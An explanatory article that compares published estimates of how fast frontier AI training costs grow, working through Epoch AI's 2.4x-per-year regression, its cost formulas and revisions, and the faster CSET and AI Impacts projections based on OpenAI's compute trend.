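# How fast is the cost of training frontier AI models growing? The published estimates compared

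## What does a growth rate of training cost measure?

Training is the stage at which computers repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers until the model does well on a large body of data. The largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The cost of one such training run has risen from a few hundred thousand dollars in 2016 to around half a billion in 2025. Several groups have estimated how fast this cost grows. The best-known estimate, from the research institute Epoch AI and Stanford University, is a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016. Other published figures imply factors from about 1.6 to more than 10 per year.

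Most of these figures concern frontier models, which use the most computation of their time, though each study defines the group differently. Epoch AI's 2024 study, for instance, counts a model if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released (the top-10 rule). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. A recent frontier model needs around 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that this would take about 400 million years if every person on Earth did one operation per second.

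### What the money buys

Nearly all the growth rates refer to the final training run, the single computation that produces the released model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes this run as the last step of a long and expensive process that begins with experiments at various scales. Using press reports of documents that investors had seen, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. The final runs of the models OpenAI released accounted for less than half of that. Epoch AI found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. So a growth rate for final runs doesn't reliably show how fast a company's whole budget is growing, unless the share spent on final runs stays about the same from year to year.

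Chips are the largest cost of the training run itself. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that AI chips made up on average 44% of the hardware and energy cost of frontier runs, the rest of the servers 29%, the network linking the servers 17%, and energy 9%. The chips are either GPUs, which companies such as Nvidia sell, or TPUs, which Google makes for itself and does not sell, so anyone outside Google has to estimate their cost. These figures exclude buildings, data-centre personnel and researchers. When Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing four models, including experiments, pay for research staff, including company shares, made up between 29% and 49% of the total.

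A cluster of chips remains usable after a training run, so analysts can count either its full purchase price or only the share of its value that the run uses up. The first is the acquisition cost. The second is the amortized cost, to which the 2024 study adds energy. Cottier and colleagues estimate an acquisition cost of $800 million and an amortized cost of $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The cloud-rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price a cloud provider would charge for each chip, so it doesn't require an estimate of the hardware's remaining value.

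Epoch AI, for example, estimated the cost of training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, in two ways. It multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip by a rental price of roughly $2 per hour and got $490 million. It also added the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity and again got $490 million. The agreement provides only limited reassurance, because both calculations use the same chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from what it calls vague public statements by xAI.

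For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives a cost of $130 million, and multiplying the three high values gives $1.2 billion. The realistic range is narrower, because all three values are unlikely to err in the same direction. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times their amortized cost estimate, which is $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

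Growth rates are sometimes quoted to two digits even though individual training costs are this uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats its growth rates as more robust than any of the individual costs behind them, and a small example shows why.

### Fitting a line to four models

If a cost grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm plotted against time forms a straight line. Log-linear regression fits such a line to the data by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. With base-10 logarithms, the slope is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

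The four costs below, all in 2023 dollars, come from the table that accompanies Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024). Epoch AI has since extended the table to 2025. GNMT was Google's translation system, and GPT-3 was OpenAI's 2020 language model.

| Model | Published | Estimated cost | Log10 of cost | Cost on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | September 2016 | $200,000 | 5.30 | $140,000 |
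| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $2 million | 6.30 | $3.7 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | 7.60 | $45 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million | 8.70 | $360 million |

To get the slope, we multiply each model's distance in years from the average date by its distance in log cost from the average log cost. The four products add up to 16.71. Dividing that by the sum of the squared date distances, 42.94, gives 0.39 OOM per year, which is a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.45, per year.

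The line smooths over changes in the growth rate. The cost grew by only 1.9 times per year from GNMT to GPT-3, then by 2.9 and 3.0 times per year over the next two intervals. The result also depends heavily on the choice of these four models, which were picked by hand. Replacing Grok 4 with Grok-2, which xAI released in August 2024 and which cost an estimated $30 million to train, lowers the factor from 2.45 to 2.0. The example therefore illustrates the method but is not evidence for the 2024 study's figure of 2.4, even though the two numbers are close.

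The example does show that errors in individual costs have little effect on the growth factor. Suppose that GNMT cost half as much as the table lists and Grok 4 cost twice as much. Both errors make the growth factor too low, and together they amount to a factor of four. Yet correcting them raises the growth factor only from 2.45 to 2.8, because the regression spreads the error over nearly nine years. An error near the middle of the period has even less effect. If GPT-3 cost twice the estimate, the growth factor would change from 2.45 to 2.41.

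Independent errors matter even less when there are more models. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI refitted its line 1,000 times, each time on a random resample of its 124 systems, with every system's training compute multiplied by its own random number between 0.5 and 2. The spread of the slopes gave a 90% confidence interval, the range of slopes compatible with the scatter of the data. The random multipliers shifted the ends of that interval by at most 0.01 OOM per year.

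### Growth factor, OOM and doubling time

Authors report the same growth in different units. Write *g* for the annual growth factor, the number by which cost multiplies each year. Then:

- OOM per year = log10(*g*)
- doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) ÷ log10(*g*), or about 3.61 ÷ (OOM per year)

| Growth factor per year | OOM per year | Doubling time (months) | Years to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
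| 1.6 | 0.20 | 17.7 | 4.9 |
| 1.9 | 0.28 | 13.0 | 3.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.38 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| 3.1 | 0.49 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 | 0.54 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| 11.5 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

The title of Cottier and Rahman's page gives a doubling time of eight months for training costs, which would mean growth by a factor of 2.8 per year. But the growth rate on the page is a factor of 2.4 per year, at which costs double every nine and a half months.

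Small differences in *g* also compound quickly. If a run costs $100 million today, its successor in five years would cost about $1 billion at 1.6 times per year, $8 billion at 2.4, and $53 billion at 3.5.

### Compute growth divided by price-performance growth

Developers publish what one needs to estimate training compute more often than they publish chip counts or training times. A growth rate of cost can come from compute too, if one also knows how much compute a dollar buys:

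cost = training compute ÷ compute per dollar

Training cost is compute divided by compute per dollar. If compute grows by a factor *f* each year and compute per dollar (price-performance) grows by a factor *p*, cost grows by a factor of *f* ÷ *p*. In orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, cost growth is compute growth minus price-performance growth.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP per second, while the formula uses total FLOP per dollar. That total is price-performance multiplied by the number of seconds the chip stays in use and by the fraction of its top speed that it reaches in practice. Epoch AI's 2023 study assumed two years of use and 35% of top speed for every system. Both numbers are guesses, but because they are the same in every year, they cancel when one year's cost is divided by another's.

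The rule reproduces that study's result fairly well. Training compute grew by 0.7 OOM per year and GPU price-performance by 0.12, so the rule gives cost growth of 0.58 OOM per year. The regression on all 124 systems gave 0.51. Most of the gap comes from rounding, because the compute figure was rounded up from 0.65 OOM per year (a doubling time of 5.6 months), and 0.65 − 0.12 = 0.53. Epoch AI attributes the rest to the two datasets containing different systems.

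More recent inputs give a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, and the performance of AI chips per dollar by a factor of 1.49 per year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, close to the factor of 3.5 per year that the same page lists for training costs. This check is rough because the two inputs cover different years. The compute estimate also has a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6, which by the same division gives cost growth of 2.7 to 4.0 times per year.

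The rule also separates the effect of higher spending from the effect of better chips. With the 2026 inputs, better chips account for 0.17 of the 0.70 OOM by which compute grows each year, or about a quarter, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Training compute grew 4.4 times per year over the longer period since 2010, and Epoch AI likewise attributes most of that growth to higher spending and some of it to better hardware.

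The rule holds for costs that rise with the number of chip-hours, such as amortized and rental costs. It can fail for acquisition cost, because a developer who trains for twice as long on the same cluster doubles the compute without buying more chips.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Doubling all four costs in the GNMT-to-Grok 4 example adds log10(2), or about 0.30, to the logarithm of each cost. The line moves up by the same amount, and its slope stays at 0.39. Any other constant factor also leaves the slope unchanged, whether it comes from a wrong chip lifetime or from using list prices when every buyer gets the same percentage discount.

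In the published studies, changing the costing method changed the estimated costs but had little effect on their growth rate. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated the costs of 48 systems in two ways, first using the average price-performance of all GPUs at the date of publication and then using the price of the Nvidia chip that the developer actually used. The second method gave costs about twice as high on average, partly because Nvidia charges a premium for data-centre chips, but the growth rate was the same. Cottier and colleagues tried different assumptions about how fast hardware loses its value. The slowest depreciation lowered the costs by 15% on average and the fastest raised them by 30%, and neither changed the growth rate significantly. They also found that cloud-rental prices gave costs about twice as high as their amortized estimates, with similar growth.

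An error that changes over time does distort the measured growth rate. If the estimates overstate cost by a factor that grows by *h* each year, the logarithm of that factor also rises in a straight line, and its slope adds to the true one. The measured growth factor is then the true one multiplied by *h*. If the overstatement in the four-model example rose steadily from nothing for GNMT to a factor of two for Grok 4, *h* would be about 1.08, and true growth of 2.45 would be measured as 2.65. Doubling every cost would leave the measured growth unchanged, even though that is a larger error for every model except Grok 4.

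Inflation is the simplest error that drifts over time, and analysts can remove it. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) republishes Epoch AI's estimates in constant 2023 dollars, adjusted using the US consumer price index. Without that adjustment, 3% annual inflation would make growth of 2.45x per year appear as 2.52x.

Other errors are harder to remove because nobody has good records of them. Epoch AI's 2023 assumption that training runs at 35% of top speed may be one source. It cites actual rates of about 20% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. If developers across the field had doubled the fraction they achieve over ten years, the fixed 35% would make later runs look too expensive relative to earlier ones and inflate the growth factor by about 7%. Discounts could also distort the growth rate. Epoch AI guessed that the largest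 buyers pay half the reported price for their chips, and that this applies to the 77% of its systems with industry involvement. If the share with industry involvement was lower in the early years than in the late ones, the discount affects the growth rate. A confidence interval around the slope does not account for these errors, since it reflects only how far the points scatter around the line, and points can lie very close to a line with the wrong slope.

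## How did Epoch AI arrive at 2.4 times per year?

The figure of 2.4 comes from a regression in the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford. They picked a set of frontier models, estimated what each final training run cost, and fitted a line to the logarithm of cost against release date. Very few developers publish both the hardware they used and the amount they paid, so the researchers had to estimate nearly every cost from chip prices and chip-hours.

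### From 796 models to 41

The models come from Epoch AI's database of notable AI systems. A system qualifies if it improved the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, has at least 1,000 citations, has at least a million monthly users, or had comparable historical importance. The database held 796 models when Cottier and colleagues used it. They kept the 276 that had a training compute estimate and were published between 1 October 2015 and 31 December 2023. They based the start date on earlier research that dates the beginning of large-scale machine learning to late 2015.

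The top-10 rule removed many of those 276 models because they were far smaller than the largest models of their day. The rule compares a model only with models that already existed when it was released, so the compute needed to qualify rises over time. In Epoch AI's online cost table, OpenAI's GPT-2 qualifies in February 2019 with about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, while the smallest model from 2023 used 10^24, about 500 times as much. The rule left 45 models in the first version of the paper and 41 in the revision. Epoch AI has since narrowed its general definition of a frontier model to the top five.

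For each model, the researchers recorded the training time, the type and number of chips, and the fraction of their top speed the chips reached, wherever the original publication gave these details. They also collected 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, covering 24 kinds of chip. They used the 52 purchase prices to calculate the amortized costs behind the estimate of 2.4 times per year, and the 90 cloud-rental prices for a separate fit, which gave a similar result.

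### The price of a chip in a working cluster

A chip is useless for training until it sits in a server that is connected to other servers. Cottier and colleagues therefore multiplied the price of each chip by two overheads:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server, including its ordinary processors, its memory, the links between its chips and the seller's markup. The researchers estimated it by comparing the price of Nvidia's eight-chip DGX servers with the price of eight separate chips. The ratio was 1.54 for the P100 chip, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. They used each of these chips' own ratio and applied the average to all other chips.

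The factor of 1.23 covers the network between servers, which the study assumes is 19% of the cost of a cluster (1 ÷ (1 − 0.19) ≈ 1.23). The 19% comes from a reference design for clusters of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and the study applied it to every cluster back to 2016. Networking may have been a smaller share of the cost of older, smaller clusters. If the share had risen from 10% to 19% over seven years, the fixed factor would overstate the cost of the early runs, but correcting it would raise the estimated growth only from 2.40 to about 2.44 times per year.

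Google's TPUs have no purchase price, so Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high estimate for each generation. The low estimate adjusts the manufacturing cost of an H100 for the TPU's lower performance and earlier date, and leaves out the cost of designing the chip. The high estimate is the price of a GPU with the same performance, which includes Nvidia's profit. The study used the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. For the TPU v4, the estimates are $2,203 and $12,119, which gives about $5,200. The result is roughly $5,000 for all four TPU generations, a third of the $15,000 that an A100 cost in 2020. These guesses matter for the trend, because growth is faster when the models trained on TPUs are left out.

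### The share of the hardware that a run uses up

Hardware loses value before a training run starts and continues to lose value during it. The amortized cost counts only the second loss. The revised paper calculates it in two steps:

value at start = acquisition cost per chip × 10^(−*r* × age)

hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × *r* × ln 10

Here *age* is the number of years between the chip becoming available and the start of training, and *r* is the depreciation rate, 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Dividing by 8,760, the hours in a year, converts them to chip-years. Multiplying *r* by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.303, converts it from powers of ten to a continuous rate of about 0.32 per year.

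The second formula is an approximation that treats the chips' value as falling in a straight line during the run, although it actually falls along a curve. For a run of a full year, the straight line gives a loss of 32% and the curve 28%. Most runs are much shorter (the median known duration in the dataset was 33 days), so the error is small. The formula needs chip-hours but not the number of chips or the length of the run separately. When a developer publishes neither, one can still calculate chip-hours by dividing training compute by the speed the chips achieved.

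Cottier and colleagues also had to estimate some dates. They assumed that buyers received GPUs 90 days after the chips went on the market, and for TPUs they used the date of Google's announcement. If nobody had reported when training began, they counted back from publication by the length of the run plus 60 days for evaluation and writing. Trying longer and shorter delays changed the costs by −4% to +10% on average and left the growth rate unchanged.

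The depreciation rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which found that the price-performance of 33 AI chips had doubled every 2.1 years. That is 0.14 OOM per year, with a range of 0.10 to 0.18. The reasoning is that an old chip is worth about what the same performance would cost new. If a dollar buys 38% more performance each year, an existing chip loses 28% of its value each year.

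That measurement uses calculations with 32-bit numbers, but developers have increasingly trained models with 16-bit numbers. Newer chips have special circuits for 16-bit calculations, and Epoch AI found that these chips ran about eight times as fast, on average, with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers. The 0.14 excludes this one-time gain, so older chips without the circuits probably lost value faster than the formula implies.

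Epoch AI calculated a more recent and somewhat higher rate of 0.17 OOM per year from quarterly chip sales between 2023 and 2025. With this rate in the formulas, the chips are worth less when training starts, but the run uses up a larger share of their remaining value. For chips that are 18 months old, the net effect is a cost about 10% higher.

The same sales data show that the smooth curve is a simplification. Price-performance improved by only 6% per year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled per year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. H100s probably held their value for a while and then lost it quickly. Assuming a smooth curve could therefore distort the estimated cost of an individual run by tens of percent, but it would change the trend only if runs tended to start late in a chip generation at one end of the period and early at the other.

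Cottier and colleagues leave chip failures out of the formula. They justify this with BLOOM, an open language model that the research collaboration BigScience trained in 2022 on 384 A100 chips. One or two chips failed per week. Even if every failure had been permanent, the chips would have lasted 3.7 years on average, and Nvidia repairs or replaces faulty chips under warranty.

### Adding electricity

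The energy cost is a product of five numbers:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power per chip × average load × PUE × chip-hours

- The electricity price is the average industrial price per kilowatt-hour in the year the model appeared.
- Rated power, in kilowatts, is the maximum that a chip and its share of the server are designed to draw.
- Average load is the fraction of that maximum they actually draw during training. The study uses 75% for GPUs and 43% for TPUs.
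- PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. The rest goes mostly to cooling. The study uses 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.25 for everyone else.

### One run, from chip price to dollars

BLOOM is a good worked example because its developers reported that training took 1.16 million chip-hours on A100s. The calculation below assumes that the chips were 18 months old when training began, that each chip and its share of the server drew up to 0.8 kilowatts, and that electricity cost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

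| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one A100 | – | $15,000 |
| With server and network | $15,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 | $30,000 |
| Value after 18 months | $30,000 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.5) | $18,500 |
| Chip-years used | 1,160,000 ÷ 8,760 | 132 |
| Hardware cost | $18,500 × 132 × 0.322 | $790,000 |
| Electricity | 1,160,000 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.25 × $0.07 | $60,000 |
| Amortized cost | $790,000 + $60,000 | $850,000 |

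Buying BLOOM's 384 chips with their servers and network would have cost about $11.5 million. The training run used up 7% of that, which roughly matches the amortized cost Cottier and colleagues report, given as $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another. For GPT-4, the share is 5%.

BLOOM is also one of only two models for which the researchers could compare their estimate with a known cost. The whole project cost about $3 million, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy, from which they infer that the run cost $1.2 million, about 40% more than the amortized estimate. The other model is OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3. Its training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 per hour, or $1.98 million, while the amortized estimate is $700,000.

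The method underestimated the training costs of both models, by a factor of 1.4 for BLOOM and 2.8 for OPT-175B. This distorts the growth rate only if the factor by which the method underestimates costs has changed over time. Both models date from 2022, so checking for a change would require at least one known cost from around 2017, and preferably several.

### The line through 41 costs

In the revised paper's main fit, costs grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude per year, or 2.4 times per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 times. At that rate, the cost of a frontier training run rises about 460-fold in seven years. If the fit used the same inflation-adjusted costs that Our World in Data republishes, this growth is on top of inflation.

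The fit has an R-squared of 0.58, which means that release dates account for 58% of the variance in the logarithm of cost. The other 42% is variation around the line, between models released at about the same time.

Release date explains 58% of the variance in log costs, which leaves 42% unexplained. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so knowing the release date reduces it by only about a third (the square root of 0.42 is 0.65). If the 41 release dates are spread out roughly like those in Epoch AI's online table, the line typically overestimates or underestimates a model's cost by a factor of four or five, which makes it a poor guide to what any particular model cost.

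Two game-playing systems from late 2019 show how large the gaps can be. In Epoch AI's table, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and cost $100,000. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2 and came out six weeks later, used 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP and cost $4 million. AlphaStar used about 60% more compute for one-fortieth of the cost. Both qualify under the top-10 rule because it ranks models by compute. Some of the scatter reflects real differences in how much compute developers got for their money and some is error in the individual estimates, but R-squared can't be used to separate the two.

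A slope can be fairly precise even when R-squared is modest, because its precision also depends on the number of points and how many years they cover. With 41 models and an R-squared of 0.58, the slope of 0.38 OOM per year has a standard error of about 0.05, which puts it more than seven standard errors from zero. There is little doubt that costs rose quickly over the period as a whole. The R-squared doesn't show whether they rose at a steady rate, because a straight line can reach the same value when growth is speeding up or slowing down.

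### Two versions of the paper

People quote the 2.4 with two different confidence intervals, because the paper exists in two versions.

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 45 | 41 |
| Growth factor per year | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Slope (OOM per year) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| R-squared | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Published interval | 2.0 to 3.1 (95%) | 2.0 to 2.9 (90%) |
| Interval at 90% | 2.0 to 3.0 (recalculated) | 2.0 to 2.9 |
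| Interval at 95% | 2.0 to 3.1 | 1.9 to 3.1 (recalculated) |

The sample shrank because the revision excludes fine-tuned versions of models already on the list. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Most of the compute behind a fine-tuned model went into the original, so listing both largely counts the same training run twice. Google's FLAN, for example, is a fine-tuned relative of its language model LaMDA. The online table still includes both, at $200,000 each.

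The revision's interval is narrower only because it is a 90% interval, while the original's is a 95% interval. The recalculated rows in the table show both versions at both levels, using the standard error calculated from each version's slope, R-squared and number of models. At either level the two intervals are almost identical. The revision's standard error is slightly larger, as expected with four fewer models and a little more scatter, so removing the fine-tuned models did not make the growth rate more certain.

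The revision also corrects the depreciation formula, which omitted the factor ln 10 in the first version. Taken literally, the original formula implies that chips lose 13% of their value per year instead of 28%. The error seems not to have affected the calculations, because Cottier and colleagues use the correct factor in a worked figure in the first version's appendix, and both versions give $90 million as the hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments.

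The revision raised the estimated growth in the electrical power needed to train frontier models from 2.0 times per year in the first version to 2.2. The estimated growth in cost stayed at 2.4 times per year, to one decimal place.

Epoch AI's summary of the study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), still gives the earlier version's figures of 45 models and a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. That interval and the later version's are each correct for their version and level, but a comparison with another study needs intervals at the same level. According to the summary's subtitle, costs grew "by a factor of 2 to 3x per year", which fits either version.

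### Eight months or nine and a half?

The title of Cottier and Rahman's data insight gives a doubling time of eight months, which doesn't match its growth rate of 2.4 times per year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) contains the same mismatch, with the same heading directly above a sentence that gives the 2.4 figure. Rounding can't explain the gap. The first version of the paper lists a doubling time of nine months for its main fit.

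The table that accompanies the insight suggests an explanation. It now contains 59 models, the latest of them Grok 4 from July 2025. Fitting a line to all 59 gives 0.44 OOM per year, a growth factor of 2.75 and a doubling time of 8.2 months. Fitting only the 51 models up to the end of 2023, where the 2024 study stopped, gives 0.39 OOM per year, a factor of 2.43 and a doubling time of 9.4 months. The costs in the table are rounded, mostly to one digit, but that has little effect on a slope fitted to so many models.

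So the heading matches the extended table, while the 2.4 in the sentence below it comes from the original study. Epoch AI most likely updated the heading when it added newer models but didn't update the text. The fit up to 2023 also gives 2.4 from a somewhat different list of models, which is a partial check on the paper, although both use the same method to estimate costs.

The figure of 2.4 times per year describes models released up to the end of 2023. Newer data on the same page imply about 2.75 times per year. The mismatch matters to anyone using the number because, over five years, the two rates lead to costs that differ by a factor of two.

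## Why did CSET's projection imply growth of about ten times per year?

The fastest published growth rate comes from *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Lohn and Musser asked how long the largest AI models could keep using more compute at the pace of the 2010s. They took a growth rate for compute that OpenAI had published in 2018, multiplied the compute by a price, and extended the result into the future, rather than fitting a trend to training costs. Their assumptions imply that costs grow by a factor of 8 to 12 per year, depending on how quickly compute gets cheaper.

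### OpenAI's compute trend

The growth rate comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system DeepMind published in 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute.

For most systems, OpenAI counted the operations from the published description of the model and its training data. For the others, it multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of that speed. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. In the resulting trend, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5 times per year, which OpenAI rounded to ten.

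Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the trend rests on only 15 systems. It also covers only compute. OpenAI thought the largest runs of the time used hardware worth a few million dollars, but gave no growth rate for cost.

### Putting a price on the line

Lohn and Musser measure compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a computer that does 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. They calculated that Google's TPU v3 would need about 57 hours for this at its advertised top speed, and that renting it for that long from Google's cloud service would cost about $450. The rest is multiplication:

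cost on the trendline = compute on the trendline × $450 per petaFLOPS-day

For the end of 2021, the line predicted a model that needs just over one million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million.

If the price stays at $450, cost grows exactly as fast as compute. Lohn and Musser also considered compute per dollar doubling every four years or every two. They give the dates in the last column. The growth in cost is the yearly growth in compute divided by the yearly growth in compute per dollar.

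| Compute per dollar | Growth in compute per dollar | Growth in cost | Cost passes US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00x per year | 11.5x per year | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | 1.19x per year | 9.7x per year | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | 1.41x per year | 8.2x per year | May 2027 |
| Doubles every year | 2.00x per year | 5.8x per year | By the end of the decade |

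Lohn and Musser had some evidence for constant prices. Amazon had charged the same for its cloud GPUs since at least 2017, and Google had done so since at least 2019. Nvidia's A100 chip did only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than the V100 from three years earlier. But they noted that Nvidia's newest chips trained models two to three times faster than those of 2017, because they could use less precise numbers. The assumption of constant prices therefore looks too pessimistic. Epoch AI later estimated that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, which is close to Lohn and Musser's two-year case. That case still gives growth of about 8 times per year.

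Assuming that chips run at full speed makes the costs too low. Lohn and Musser say that researchers reach at most roughly 30% to 50% of top speed in practice, and that GPT-3 probably cost closer to $4.6 million than the $1.65 million their method gives. They deliberately chose the low price to avoid overstating how soon the trend would become unaffordable. Raising all the costs by the ratio of 4.6 to 1.65 would leave the growth factor unchanged and bring the GDP date forward by only about five months.

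### GPT-3 was already below the line

GPT-3 needed about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days of compute, or $1.65 million. The trendline predicted that the largest model on the day of GPT-3's release would need 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, or $9.4 million. GPT-3 was therefore more than eight months behind a trend that doubled every 3.4 months. The $1.65 million is close to the $2 million in Epoch AI's cost table, although the two sources give different growth rates for costs.

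Other numbers in the report also fit poorly with a doubling every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser write that this pace continued more or less without interruption from AlexNet to GPT-3, and that compute rose 600,000-fold between the two. But a 600,000-fold increase over about 7.7 years is growth of 5.7 times per year. Doubling every 3.4 months is growth of 11.5 times per year, which would have raised compute about 140 million-fold over the same period.

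We can see where the difference comes from by extending the line in both directions from its value of 20,000 at GPT-3's release. The compute figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, come from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*.

| Model | Date | Estimated compute (petaFLOPS-days) | Trendline | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0055 | 0.00015 | 40 times above |
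| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | 35 | 50 times above |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 | 20,000 | 5.5 times below |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 230,000 | 19 million | 80 times below |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 580,000 | 110 million | 190 times below |

AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are far above the line because a regression line runs through the middle of its data, and OpenAI's data included some very small training runs. For example, DeepMind's Atari-playing program DQN used 0.000027 petaFLOPS-days. So the line was well below the record in 2017, even though Lohn and Musser describe it as the trend for the most compute-intensive models. Comparing GPT-3 with the line therefore understates how much compute growth in the largest training runs had slowed.

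The slope matched the growth between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, about 12 times per year. But GPT-3, which came out more than two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, used only about twice as much compute. Lyzhov (2021) made this point a year before the CSET report, in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. He found that the compute of the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend would have required about ten doublings.

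Sevilla and colleagues offer an explanation for the steep slope. In a dataset of 123 systems, they found a separate group of very large models, all from big companies, that began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. These models used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as expected from the existing trend. Compute doubled every 9.9 months within this group, which is growth of 2.3 times per year, and every 5.7 months among the smaller systems, which is growth of 4.3 times per year. A single line from small models in 2012 to company projects in 2017 includes the jump between the groups, so it is steeper than the trend in either one.

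This explanation depends on how one divides the systems. Sevilla and colleagues say that they first chose the large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards, and the 9.9 months come from only 16 models. But OpenAI's sample gave too steep a slope even without this division, since Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months across all their systems since 2010. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same research, concludes that many analyses based on OpenAI's trend were biased towards rapid growth by about a factor of two. That factor applies to the doubling time. The effect on annual growth is larger, because compute that doubles every six months grows 4 times per year instead of 11.5.

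### An earlier projection from the same trend

Ryan Carey had made a similar calculation less than two months after OpenAI published its trend. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, he concluded that the cost of the largest AI experiments was rising tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years, equivalent to growth of 5.2 to 7.7 times per year.

Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's original wording, which gives the same number. Carey assumed the price of compute would fall tenfold every 12 years, as in recent data, or every 4 years, as in the long-run trend.

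Carey makes a small mistake when he converts the doubling time to a growth rate. A doubling time of 3.5 months means a tenfold rise every 0.969 years, or 1.032 orders of magnitude per year (1 ÷ 0.969). In his footnote, he subtracts the price trend from 0.969 instead of 1.032, so his growth rates are somewhat too low.

| Price of compute falls tenfold every | Growth in cost, as published | Growth in cost, corrected |
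|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 7.7x per year | 8.9x per year |
| 4 years | 5.2x per year | 6.1x per year |

The corrected range of 6.1 to 8.9 overlaps with the range of 8.2 to 11.5 from CSET's three main cases. The overlap is not independent evidence of such fast growth, because both calculations start from OpenAI's 15 systems.

Carey estimated when the trend would become unaffordable. He started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run, and assumed that the US government would spend at most $200 billion on one experiment. Costs would reach that limit in five to six years, by 2023 or 2024. They would reach a private company's limit of $20 billion in 3.5 to 4.5 years.

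### A projection is different from a fit

Epoch AI got its figure of 2.4 times per year by fitting a trend to estimated costs. The CSET and AI Impacts figures are projections based on the growth rate of compute, adjusted for prices and applied to models that didn't exist yet. Lohn and Musser priced only one actual model at the time of its release, GPT-3. Its estimated cost was far below their line, but this didn't affect their growth rate because they never fitted the line to costs.

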